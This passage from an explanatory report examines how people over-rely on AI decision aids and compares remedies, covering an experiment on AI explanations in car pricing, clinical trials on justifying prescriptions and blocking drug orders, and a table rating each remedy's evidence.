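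The AI had been 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its input data until it was right only half the time. Participants didn't learn how well they or the AI were doing. On average, they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one for 1.0 of the twelve cars and corrected a wrong answer for 0.6, so the advice made them slightly less accurate.

People who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also trusted its competence more and gave it more responsibility for the outcome, and both of these went with giving up more correct answers. Matschak and colleagues estimated the separate links between perceived transparency and harmful switching:

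| Link | Estimated effect on correct answers given up |
|---|---|
| Directly | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through giving the AI responsibility | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Transparency seemed to help people resist wrong advice, but trust and responsibility more than cancelled this benefit. None of the links to accepting correct advice was significant on its own.

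The experiment is weaker evidence against explanations than this suggests. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, so everything after the first step is a correlation between survey answers and earlier behaviour. To measure responsibility, they asked participants, for example, whether the outcome was "largely due to the AI's estimation". Someone who had just switched to the AI's answer several times could truthfully agree. These questions measured how much credit people gave the AI, not how responsible they felt.

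Some participants saw explanations and others didn't. The correlation between seeing them and giving up correct answers was 0.105, which could easily be chance with 200 people. The correlation with giving the AI responsibility was 0.100. The explanations therefore didn't clearly increase or reduce reliance on wrong advice. Mispricing a used car also had no consequences for the participants, and someone with more at stake, such as a radiologist, might study an explanation more critically.

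If an AI's explanation pointed to a harmless calcification, a radiologist who feared blame could more easily defend overriding the AI. A persuasive explanation, though, would give the radiologist an excuse to agree. Participants in the experiment faced no blame, so its results can't show which is more likely.

### Who has to give reasons

Many systems ask for a written reason only when a person overrules them. This puts all of the extra work and scrutiny on decisions to overrule the system, though the rule looks sensible because overrides are rarer and may be mistakes.

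Daniella Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested whether requiring doctors to justify antibiotic prescriptions in writing would reduce needless prescribing. In some of the 47 US primary care practices they studied, doctors who prescribed antibiotics for infections that antibiotics don't cure had to type a justification, which went into the patient's record. The rate of needless prescribing in these practices fell from 23.2% to 5.2%. It also fell from 24.1% to 13.1% in practices without any of the trial's measures, so the researchers estimated that the justifications lowered the rate by about 7 percentage points.

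Discouraging one choice helped in that trial because that choice was nearly always wrong. But when an AI's recommendation is wrong, as it sometimes is, discouraging people from departing from it does harm. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) saw this kind of harm with a more forceful measure, software that almost completely blocked doctors from combining a blood thinner with an antibiotic that makes it riskier. Doctors gave up the order in 57% of cases, against 14% in a comparison group. Their trial ended early because four patients had waited for treatment they needed.

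Requiring a justification for agreeing with the AI, as well as for overriding it, should remove the bias towards agreement. In the earlier model, a fixed penalty of 0.5 for every override moved the radiologist's threshold for another scan away from 10%, in the AI's favour. If agreement also needs a justification, it carries the same penalty, so the two cancel out and the threshold returns to 10%. This offsets the extra effort of overriding the AI but doesn't address the fear of overriding it and being wrong.

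A radiologist who had to write forty extra justifications a night would soon be repeating the same sentence. A hospital could instead ask for reasons on a random tenth of scans, chosen before the radiologist decides. Someone who overruled the tool on 5 scans in 100 would have to explain an override about once in 200 scans, and disagreeing with the tool would be no more likely to prompt questions than agreeing with it.

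Matschak and colleagues suggest asking people to justify changing their own answer to match the AI's, but they didn't test this. The requirement favors keeping one's original answer. That might have helped with a tool that was right half the time, but with a very accurate one it could discourage people from accepting good corrections. Matschak and colleagues also suggest reminding users that the final decision is theirs. Kupfer and colleagues tested a stronger version of that reminder on people choosing job applicants, and it didn't significantly increase checking.

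### The remedies compared

In the table, "tested" means a study measured the pattern, or behaviour very close to it, in people using an automated aid or checking someone's work. "Indirect" means the support is from a model or a related setting. "Untested" means none of the studies described so far measured the effect.

| Remedy | Over-reliance | Defensive compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Naming one person for each check | Tested: more checking in a simulation, no clear benefit from required double checks of drugs | Untested; may worsen it |
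| Shielding doctors from liability | Indirect: results conflict; may worsen it | Indirect: results conflict |
| Reporting errors without punishment | Untested | Indirect: people report far more |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Tested: results conflict | Indirect: mock jurors were more lenient after two readings |
| Waiting for the AI's answer or having to ask for it | Tested: fewer wrong suggestions followed | Untested |
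| Planting errors | Indirect: people miss fewer targets when they are common | Untested; may worsen it if scores count against people |
| Explaining the AI's answers | Tested: no clear effect in the car-price experiment | Untested |
| Justifying overrides only | Indirect: likely to worsen it | Indirect: likely to worsen it |
| Justifying agreement and overrides alike | Untested | Untested |
| Disclosing where or how often the AI fails | Tested: specific descriptions helped, general warnings did little | Indirect: mock jurors were more lenient in one case |
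| Deleting the AI's result | Untested | Indirect: five radiologists agreed slightly less with wrong results |
| Withholding some recommendations | Untested | Indirect: a mathematical model supports it |
| Reviewing how people checked, whatever they decided | Indirect: research on accountability supports it | Indirect: a mathematical model supports it |
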